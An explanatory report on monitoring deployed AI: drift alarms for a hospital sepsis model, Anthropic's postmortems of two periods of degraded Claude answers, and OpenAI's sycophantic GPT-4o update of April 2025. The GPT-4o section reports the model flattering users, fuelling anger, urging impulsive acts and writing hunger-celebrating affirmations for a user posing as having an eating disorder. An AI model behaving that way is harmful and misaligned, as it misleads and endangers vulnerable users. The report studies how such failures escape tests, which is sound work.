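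For some predictions, the ground truth is never recorded. To apply Sepsis-3, a widely used definition of sepsis, to hospital records, researchers have to look for signs that doctors suspected an infection, typically an order for antibiotics and a culture (a test for bacteria). Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that their study therefore left out patients with sepsis who were never treated for it. If both the doctors and the model miss a case, the model's error appears in the records as a correct prediction.

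### Estimating performance without labels

When outcomes are late or missing, a hospital can try to estimate a model's accuracy from the model's confidence, without checking its predictions. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning that 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. Suppose it makes 600 predictions with 90% confidence and 400 with 60%. The expected number of correct predictions is 540 + 240 = 780, or 78%. If difficult cases become more common and the split changes to 300 and 700, the estimate falls to 69%.

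Concept drift breaks this method. If the mix stays at 600 and 400, but the answers given with 90% confidence are now right 70% of the time, the true accuracy is 66%. The estimate stays at 78% because the model's confidence hasn't changed. The method would also have been a poor choice for the original sepsis model, which Wong, Otles and colleagues found was poorly calibrated before the pandemic.

Another approach is to train a second model on old cases with known outcomes to predict when the main model will be wrong. The second model can pick up more complicated patterns than a confidence score can, but it also relies on the causes of past errors still applying. Label-free estimates are useful until outcomes arrive, but a hospital still needs those outcomes to check whether the estimates were right.

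### How well drift alarms predict real losses

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues tested how closely drift alarms follow real losses in performance in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026). They took two public models that look for disease in chest X-rays and altered a set of 2,000 images in 30 ways, such as by blurring, rotating or brightening them. A drift test on the models' internal representations of the images raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations, compared with 52% for a test on the models' outputs.

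The trials also included changes to the internal representation that could not affect the model's outputs. Each model computes its outputs as Wh + b, where h is the representation and W and b are fixed numbers. Adding a nonzero δ to h changes h but not the outputs if Wδ = 0. In all six trials with such changes, the test on the representation raised an alarm and the test on the outputs did not.

Badea and colleagues then used the drift signals to predict how much the models' Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, would worsen. The best predictor was the change in the average predicted probability. Signals from the internal representation did no better than predicting the same average loss every time. However, a signal from the representation best predicted losses in AUC.

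The exact alarm rates may not hold elsewhere, because neither X-ray model reached the accuracy that the researchers had required in advance, and software filters only approximate changes in a real hospital. The six trials with harmless changes are more widely relevant, because they rest on algebra that applies to any model with this kind of final layer.

Evidence from real hospitals also shows that data can drift without a matching drop in a model's performance. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, analysed 239,235 chest X-rays from an Ontario hospital group before and after COVID-19 appeared. Their drift test detected the pandemic, with a delay, while the model's average AUC hardly moved. But that average covered 14 conditions, and in other experiments the scores for single conditions changed more than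 the averages. With 500 images, the test also couldn't detect even a large increase in the share of male patients. Detection became possible with 4,000 images, which a small clinic might need months to collect.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues monitored a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients, using records from 143,049 patients in Toronto. Alarms went off when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, a change that lowered the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease by 0.12. No alarm followed when two other hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which helps to diagnose heart attacks, although Finlayson and colleagues list that upgrade as a typical cause of problems. Detection also depended on the period compared. The pandemic as a whole didn't register as a shift, but a rolling 14-day window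 detected one in April 2020.

The size of a shift is a poor guide to its importance. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that losing a whole group of data columns may have little effect, while a short delay in updating one other input can do substantial damage. The effect depends on how heavily the model relies on each input.

Retraining after every alarm isn't a safe answer either. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) studied models that learn continuously from incoming data. More correct drift alarms were correlated with a higher error rate in 12 of 29 configurations and with a lower error rate in only two. These are only correlations, and they were sensitive to how the researchers matched alarms to drifts, but they give little support to the idea that more detection automatically improves models.

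Kore and colleagues propose a more modest use for drift alarms, as a prompt for the hospital to label a fresh sample of cases and measure performance again. This makes sense when labels are expensive, because the alarm only has to show where to look. The alarm can still miss pure concept drift, so the hospital should also label some cases on a regular schedule.

### When an alert changes the outcome

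Even complete outcome data can mislead if the model has influenced the outcomes. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 patients would develop a condition without extra treatment. The model flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 60, so its precision is 40% and its recall is 67%. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent half of the 40 cases. The records then show 20 cases among the flagged patients and 20 among the rest, which gives a precision of 20% and a recall of 50%. If the treatment had prevented all 40 cases, both figures would be zero, even though the model had helped doctors prevent those cases.

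Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction:

true precision = observed precision − CE / P(alert)

CE is the model's effect on the overall rate of the condition. In the example, the model flagged 10% of patients and the rate fell from 6% to 4%, so CE is −0.02. The corrected precision is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40, the true figure. The correction worked well in the researchers' simulations, where they knew how effective the treatment was. A hospital has to estimate that effectiveness, and the estimate will be wrong if treated and untreated patients differ in ways the records don't capture.

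A hospital could avoid the problem by withholding alerts for a random group of patients and checking the model's predictions for them. That would give the most reliable measure of accuracy, but it may put those patients at risk if the alerts work.

With sepsis, the bias can also run in the opposite direction. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help determine whether the patient counts as a sepsis case. A false alarm can then count as a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues raised this concern about their own study of the newer Epic model. They found no significant rise in sepsis rates after hospitals introduced it, which is somewhat reassuring. But these hospitals had already been using the old model's alerts, so the earlier rates may have contained the same bias.

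### The sepsis model and hospital monitoring since 2021

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems, while the old version ran in the background without sending alerts. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

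The model still produces many false alarms. With the alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's setting could therefore miss far more cases than it expected, or give its nurses more alerts than they could handle. The researchers recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients, and note that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without this testing.

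The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, is still gathering information on how to monitor these systems. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), open until December 1, 2025, asked how hospitals and manufacturers measure the performance of AI devices in use, what prompts them to investigate further, and how they respond to a decline. The agency noted that most testing relies on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital. The request, which is neither draft nor final guidance, treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing. Any eventual guidance would need to separate them, because a manufacturer could otherwise satisfy it with input tests that can't detect concept drift.

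*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) still lists drift detection among the unsolved problems. The NIST report is based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers.

According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new sepsis model by August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one. Some of them may have good reason to, since the old model performed much better at certain sites than at Michigan. But a hospital that hadn't checked it against its own patients' outcomes couldn't know whether it was one of those sites.

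## Two periods of degraded answers from Claude

Claude, a family of language models from the AI company Anthropic, twice gave worse answers for weeks because of changes to the software around the models. In the case of Michigan's sepsis model in spring 2020, the patients had changed and the model had not. Drift tests on users' requests would not have helped with Claude, because the requests weren't causing the problem. Both times, users noticed the problem before Anthropic's own tests detected it, and the company later published a postmortem explaining what had gone wrong.

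### Three server faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the first period to three overlapping bugs. On August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured these servers for an upcoming feature that would let the model take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once, and they gave worse answers to shorter requests. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31.

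Some users fared much worse than average because routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

On August 25, Anthropic introduced a faulty configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking from the likely ones. The faulty configuration occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

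The remaining bug was in the compiler, the software that turns Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token, because parts of the calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision and gave different results for which token was most probable. They added a workaround. In late August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second problem. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and it sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug could appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had debugging tools running.

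Anthropic confirmed this bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. User reports then pointed to the bug in Opus 3, and Anthropic fixed it there on September 12. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too because they suspected the model was affected.

### From the first complaints to the fixes

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

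The first notice about answer quality on Anthropic's public status page concerned Opus 4.1 and Opus 4. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), a copy of the notice, dates it to August 29. The fault in Opus 4.1 had already ended by then, having lasted from August 25 to the early hours of August 28. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, put its length at 56.5 hours and found it notable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. Sonnet 4 requests had been misrouted for more than three weeks by August 29, and the misrouting began to spread that day.

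Anthropic opened a broader incident in the first week of September, according to its status-page log, *Model output quality* (2025). Anthropic deployed the routing fix on September 4, 30 days after the fault began. About four weeks of that time passed before it opened the incident, so a faster repair could have saved only a few days.

But those last few days mattered a good deal. At 0.8% a day, the requests affected over the first 24 days add up to about 19% of one day's Sonnet 4 traffic. If the share averaged just 5% over the next six days (Anthropic published only the peak), the requests affected in those days add up to 30%. A small, unnoticed fault can grow when someone changes something unrelated, and Anthropic didn't immediately connect the jump in complaints on August 29 with the change to its traffic.

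### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

The second period involved Claude Code rather than the servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that affected different users at different times.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 the company reversed the change. Its tests had already shown "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort, but it had judged the shorter wait worth the loss, a decision it later called wrong.

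The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made earlier edits. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the program deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also prevented the system from reusing stored copies of the conversation, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

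On April 16, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with a user's request. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

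Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March but didn't publish its explanation until April 23. In the meantime, according to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude*, the head of Claude Code, Boris Cherny, rejected claims of a secret downgrade and pointed to changes the company had announced, including the lower default effort. Those changes were real and probably accounted for some of the complaints. But having a correct explanation for some complaints makes it easy to stop looking for the cause of the others, and the bug that erased reasoning was active for part of this time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, quotes users who felt "gaslit". LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers needed information during the problem, rather than a detailed account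 several weeks later.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

| Fault | Active | Exposed | Why checks didn't stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | August 5 – September 4, 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | Noisy evaluations |
| Corrupted output | August 25 – September 2, 2025 | Some requests on TPU servers | No release test for stray characters |
| Compiler error | Late August – September 12, 2025 | Haiku 3.5, Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | Appeared only in certain configurations |
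| Lower reasoning effort | March 4 – April 7, 2026 | Users who kept the default | Anthropic measured the loss and accepted it |
| Erased reasoning | March 26 – April 10, 2026 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Rare state, which internal experiments also hid |
| Shorter answers | April 16–20, 2026 | Claude Code users | Narrow evaluations |

An evaluation can miss a decline in a model's answers because it is noisy or because it is narrow. A noisy evaluation measures the right thing with too much random variation, while a narrow one leaves out the tasks on which the model got worse. More test items reduce noise, but they fix a narrow test only if they cover the missing tasks. In 2025, Anthropic said its evaluations missed the degradation because of noise and because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent that makes a syntax error may notice and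 correct it, so the user loses time while the final score stays the same.

Most of the faults affected only part of the traffic. The symptoms differed by platform in 2025, and by date and how people used the product in 2026. In both periods, the complaints together looked like an inconsistent decline with no obvious single cause.

In 2026, many of Anthropic's staff used versions of the product meant for testing new features, rather than the version customers had. An internal experiment made the bug that erased reasoning hard to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The faulty code had also passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

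Privacy rules slowed the 2025 investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. These limits protect users, but they often prevented engineers from seeing the bad answers they needed to reproduce a bug.

### What the 2025 remedies did for the 2026 faults

After the first period, Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, continuous quality tests on its live systems, and better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy. It also added a release test for unexpected characters and switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens. Neither of these two changes was relevant to the 2026 faults, because none of those faults involved choosing tokens.

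Continuous tests of the servers wouldn't have caught the 2026 faults, because the servers were working. The tests may have helped narrow the search, since Anthropic could immediately confirm that its API, the interface other programs use to reach the models, was unaffected. But a test that sends questions straight to a model bypasses Claude Code's prompt, default settings and session handling, where all three faults were. To catch the erased reasoning, a test would have had to run inside Claude Code, sit idle for over an hour and then resume the task.

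More sensitive evaluations were relevant to the prompt change. They should detect a 3% drop, but the evaluations Anthropic ran before release didn't include the one that showed it. The tools for handling reports were relevant to all three faults. Anthropic says it was ultimately able to find the problems because users sent feedback through the program or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. Its full explanation still came 50 days after the first change.

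Anthropic's promises from 2026 fit that year's faults just as closely. It said that more staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, that every change to the system prompt would go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and that any change that might reduce intelligence would get a waiting period and a gradual rollout. These steps are sensible, but they mostly cover the layer that failed most recently. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that users also worry that Claude Code hands some tasks to the cheaper Haiku model, which shows up only in detailed logs. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't discuss this.

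### How many answers it takes to see a drop

Suppose that a model normally succeeds on 80% of test items. The number of items needed to detect a fall from p₁ to p₂ is roughly

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of catching a real drop. Anthropic hasn't published how much worse the answers to misrouted requests were, so the table assumes a loss of 20 percentage points.

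| Comparison | Success rates | Drop in points | Items per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after a change that costs 3 points | 80% and 77% | 3 | 2,900 |
| All traffic, 0.8% misrouted | 80% and 79.84% | 0.16 | 980,000 |
| All traffic, 16% misrouted | 80% and 76.8% | 3.2 | 2,600 |
| Healthy and faulty servers | 80% and 60% | 20 | 80 |

At 0.8% misrouting, the average falls by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points, which is too little for an ordinary evaluation to detect. Anthropic could have run a much larger test and still missed the fault for most of August, whereas sending 80 questions to each type of server would probably have exposed it. Even without knowing where to look, the company could have sent 10,000 test questions through the normal routing and recorded which server answered each one. About 80 would have gone to the faulty servers.

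Splitting the results adds comparisons, and each one is another chance of a false alarm. With 20 groups of servers and a 5% risk for each, one false alarm per round is normal. Dividing the 5% by 20 keeps the overall risk at about 5% but raises the number of items needed per group from 80 to about 150, which is still far fewer than 980,000.

A company can also save items by giving both versions of a system the same questions. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use only the questions on which the two versions get different results. If the versions are equally good, about half of these differences should favour each one. Under the null hypothesis, the variance of the measured drop is the share of differing results divided by the number of questions, so the requirement is approximately

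N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of differing results / drop²

If the two versions' results differ on 10% of questions, detecting a 3-point drop takes about 870 questions when both versions answer the same ones, compared with 2,900 per version when each answers a separate set. Kübler and colleagues used about 20,000 questions and found that a 0.3-point drop in a compressed model was statistically significant.

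They also showed that a changed result isn't by itself evidence of harm. Even with random sampling switched off, rounding errors changed 1.3% to 2.8% of results when a model was rerun or moved to different hardware or software that should have made no difference. The answers to some questions hardly ever change, and dropping those questions reduces the computing a test needs. After the researchers removed nearly half of a 12,032-question benchmark, the remaining questions still captured 86% to 89% of the differences between the original model and two compressed versions.

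Even with pairing, a fault that affects very little traffic is hard to detect. If only 2% of results differ, finding a 0.16-point drop takes about 61,000 questions. Separating the servers would help Anthropic far more than refining the average.

Anthropic's 3% figure for the prompt change also calls for some caution. Anthropic didn't publish the number of test items, and the figure comes from one evaluation among several, which tends to exaggerate an effect. A drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 is less likely to be chance than a drop in only one of them. Removing the line had almost no downside, so Anthropic was right to reverse the change immediately, whether or not the drop was real.

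### Testing the system that users get

OpenAI had a similar problem in autumn 2025 with Codex, its coding agent. Complaints increased around the launch of a new model on September 15, but staff saw nothing wrong in their own use or in the main product metrics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team investigated anyway. The team moved all employees to the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off for some users), which left fewer differences to check.

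The team then evaluated the production system separately for each type of hardware and each version of the program. Some older hardware did slightly worse, and an analysis of user retention gave this finding some support, so OpenAI took the hardware out of service. Engineers also found a bug that made the model switch languages partway through an answer. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, too few to change an overall average much.

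The investigation found no single large fault. Part of the decline came from how people used Codex. When a conversation gets too long, the program summarises it and continues from the summary. This was happening in more sessions, and tests showed that performance fell with each summary. If OpenAI had tested only short tasks on a clean setup, it would have missed this, for the same reason that Anthropic's tests missed the sessions that had sat idle.

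Gradual rollouts also create a comparison group, because some users have the change and others don't yet. Anthropic already released changes to small groups first in 2025, which evidently wasn't enough. A rollout works as a test only if someone compares the two groups and waits for enough results. If a product has 100,000 sessions a day and 1% of them get the change, it takes three days to collect the 2,900 sessions needed to see a 3-point drop, and something has to grade each one. The group also has to include unusual cases, such as sessions that resume after a long break. If the comparison misses a problem, the rollout at least limits how many people get the worse version.

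### Complaints as a measure of quality

Complaint totals are diluted in the same way as average scores. Suppose a company gets 100 complaints on a normal day, give or take about ten, and that complaints rise in proportion to failed answers. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the failure rate goes from 20% to 20.16%, and the company can expect 100.8 complaints, an increase nobody would notice. At 16% misrouting it can expect 116, which stands out within a few days. Anthropic saw much the same pattern in August 2025, when weeks of unremarkable feedback were followed by a spike on August 29.

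Now suppose that every complaint records which server produced the answer. The faulty servers handle 0.8% of requests and would normally account for eight of the 1,000 complaints in ten days. With twice the failure rate, they account for 16. A count that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the company has reason to investigate those servers about two weeks before the spike. OpenAI built this kind of link during its investigation, which let its engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it. They were soon triaging more than 100 reports a day. Recording the program version and recent changes with each complaint would make faults like those of 2026 traceable in the same way.

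Users sometimes provide much better evidence than a complaint. On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. VentureBeat reports that she found less reasoning and more edits made without research, starting in February. The symptoms resemble the faults that Anthropic later confirmed, but her start date is earlier than any of them. Anthropic had also begun hiding some of the model's reasoning from the interface in February, which can make it look to users as if the model is reasoning less. Its staff said that this change affected how users were measuring the reasoning.

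Other evidence was weaker than it looked. In April 2026, BridgeMind, a benchmark company, announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% accuracy, but the first test had used six tasks and the second 30. On the six tasks they shared, the score had slipped from 87.6% to 85.4%, according to Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher. Another public tracker used an existing coding benchmark. One of the benchmark's co-authors objected on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, that the tracker ran only 50 tasks once a day. At an 80% success rate, chance can move such a score by up to 11 points either way. He suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which would reduce that variation to about two points or less.

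The same discussion shows that a quick response is possible. A member of the Claude Code team confirmed that a fault was introduced on January 26, 2026, and that the company reversed it on January 28.

Anthropic therefore had good reasons to be sceptical of complaints, but in both periods the scepticism delayed it by weeks. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, noted that the complaints were grounded in real problems. Complaints also depend on someone seeing the answers. One user quoted by InfoQ said that people working with Claude directly can see a decline and correct for it, while in an automated process it may go unnoticed until several tasks later. As more work runs without a person present, a company could get fewer complaints about the same number of bad answers.

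### A second model as judge

All of these comparisons need a way to decide whether an answer is good. Code can often be checked by running it, but many other answers have to be read, and a second language model can read far more of them than people can. For *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. This shows that reading transcripts with a model is practical at that scale, but not that a model's grades can be trusted, because it estimated the length of tasks rather than the quality of answers. Where privacy rules allow it, a model could also score conversations that engineers aren't permitted to open.

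Errors by the judge shrink the difference it is supposed to measure:

measured drop = true drop × (recall − false positive rate)

A judge that flags 80% of bad answers and 10% of good ones would flag 24% of all answers when 20% are bad, and 26.1% when 23% are bad. A 3-point drop in quality would therefore show up as a 2.1-point change, and detecting it would take about 6,700 answers per group instead of 2,900. The judge is still worth using if it costs much less than a human reviewer.

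A change in the judge is more dangerous. If an update raises its false positive rate from 10% to 14%, the share of flagged answers rises from 24% to 27.2% and the model appears to have got worse when it hasn't. A company should therefore keep the judge's version fixed, check it regularly against a sample graded by people, and run it on separate servers from the model so that one fault can't damage both the answers and the grades.

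Anthropic's second postmortem describes how engineers gave the code containing the bug that erased reasoning to their automated review tool again after they had found the bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This was a single bug, and reviewing code differs from grading answers, but a judge's success is also likely to depend on which model is used and what information it receives. Even a good judge might see nothing wrong if it is shown only the final answer from a session with erased reasoning, because the forgetting and repetition happened earlier in the session. A judge also grades only the qualities that its instructions mention, so it can give high marks to a model with a harmful trait that nobody thought to measure.

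## ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. None of OpenAI's release tests measured this harmful trait. The update had done well in those tests and in a trial with real users, but the trial may have gone well because people like an agreeable chatbot.

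### From release to rollback

OpenAI explained the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, three days later, in the much more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which contains most of the dates.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The update reaches all users |
| April 26–27 | OpenAI monitors early use and feedback, and by Sunday concludes that the model is misbehaving |
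| Late on Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI edits the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday, April 28 | The rollback to the earlier version begins, and takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | OpenAI publishes its first account |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its second account |

Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that users noticed the flattery soon after the launch. OpenAI was monitoring user feedback, among other signals, that weekend, so complaints probably reached it within three days of the first release. Some answers could have caused harm. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

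OpenAI recognised the problem within days, whereas Anthropic took weeks to recognise its misrouted requests. The update reached everyone rather than a small share of traffic, and a single conversation could reveal the flattery. OpenAI could also limit the damage quickly by editing the system prompt before it knew what had gone wrong in training.

### How user approval changed the model

To train a chat model, OpenAI takes a base model, trains it on good answers written by people or other models, and then uses reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

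The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how memory and newer data were used. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple model shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose that training scores each answer as

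reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

where w is the weight on user approval. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval | Reward for candid answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer ranks above the candid one once w exceeds one-third. If w starts at 0.2 and two changes each add 0.1, either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but both together put the flattering answer ahead. Testing the changes separately would not reveal the reversal. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

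### Why the tests looked favourable

OpenAI tested the new model on fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results looked good overall. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. It had no release test for sycophancy. Without measuring sycophancy, OpenAI couldn't set a limit on it, so the model could have become far more sycophantic without failing any test.

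The A/B test with users was misleading in a different way. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old one. The new model seemed popular. But OpenAI had just trained it on users' ratings, so a rise in those ratings showed that the training had worked without showing that the answers were better for users.

Collecting more data doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 70% of ratings are positive for the old model, and flattery raises the figure to 74%. With 1,000 ratings for each model, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0 to 8 percentage points. With 100,000, it runs from 3.6 to 4.4. The company can then be almost certain that ratings went up, but it still can't tell whether the answers improved. With the noisy evaluations at Anthropic, by contrast, a large enough sample would have exposed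 the fault.

To catch sycophancy, a company needs a measure that gets worse as the model becomes more agreeable. It could ask the model factual questions twice, once neutrally and once with the user insisting on a wrong answer, and count how often the model gives in. In its first account, OpenAI proposed giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret following flattering advice, but the results arrive late, and someone a chatbot has convinced of a false theory may stay satisfied for months.

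### The testers who had doubts

Before each release, OpenAI's experts talk to the new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but OpenAI hadn't explicitly included it in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

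OpenAI then went with its favourable numbers over these impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The detection chain failed at this decision, after people had flagged the problem, if vaguely, and others had considered the warning.

That decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine, and a company that stopped for every such doubt might release very little. But the A/B test was a poor reason to overrule the testers. Users would have liked either a better model or a more flattering one, so OpenAI couldn't tell from their approval which it had built.

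### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said in May that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. Some updates would first go to volunteers for direct feedback, and OpenAI would announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In *2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first account thin but compared the second, which explained a personality bug, to a good outage postmortem.

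The rule on blocking launches is probably the most valuable of these changes, because testers with the power to stop a release might catch a trait that nobody has written a test for, whereas a sycophancy test detects only sycophancy. The rule works only if managers are willing to delay a popular model.

OpenAI took longer to close the known gaps. In May, it acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of release testing. It still launched the August 15 version of GPT-5 without dedicated tests for emotional reliance or for users with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that when the company later ran such tests, that version avoided disallowed content in 51% of the emotional reliance cases and 27% of the mental health cases. An updated version from October 3 scored 98% and 93%.

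Those gains probably overstate the improvement. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older version was bound to score poorly, and the scores don't represent ordinary conversations. Clinicians still found a substantial improvement when they compared the October model with a different baseline, GPT-4o. In difficult conversations, the October model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, depending on the subject.

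### Estimating distress among ChatGPT's users

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI also published estimates of the share of users who show signs of serious distress or dependence, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The last column below applies these shares to 800 million weekly users, the total that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given earlier that month, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

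| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. The share of messages for suicide also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

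To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and used a system that flags matching conversations in real traffic. Because such conversations are rare, small errors in flagging have a large effect on the estimates. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and that it had to accept some false positives to get useful recall. It did not publish its recall or false positive rate alongside the estimates.

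The standard correction for such errors is

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

If the system flags 0.07% of users, the true share depends heavily on the two unpublished numbers. The error rates here are invented.

| Recall | False positive rate | True share | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0.14% | 1.1 million |
| 80% | 0.03% | 0.05% | 400,000 |
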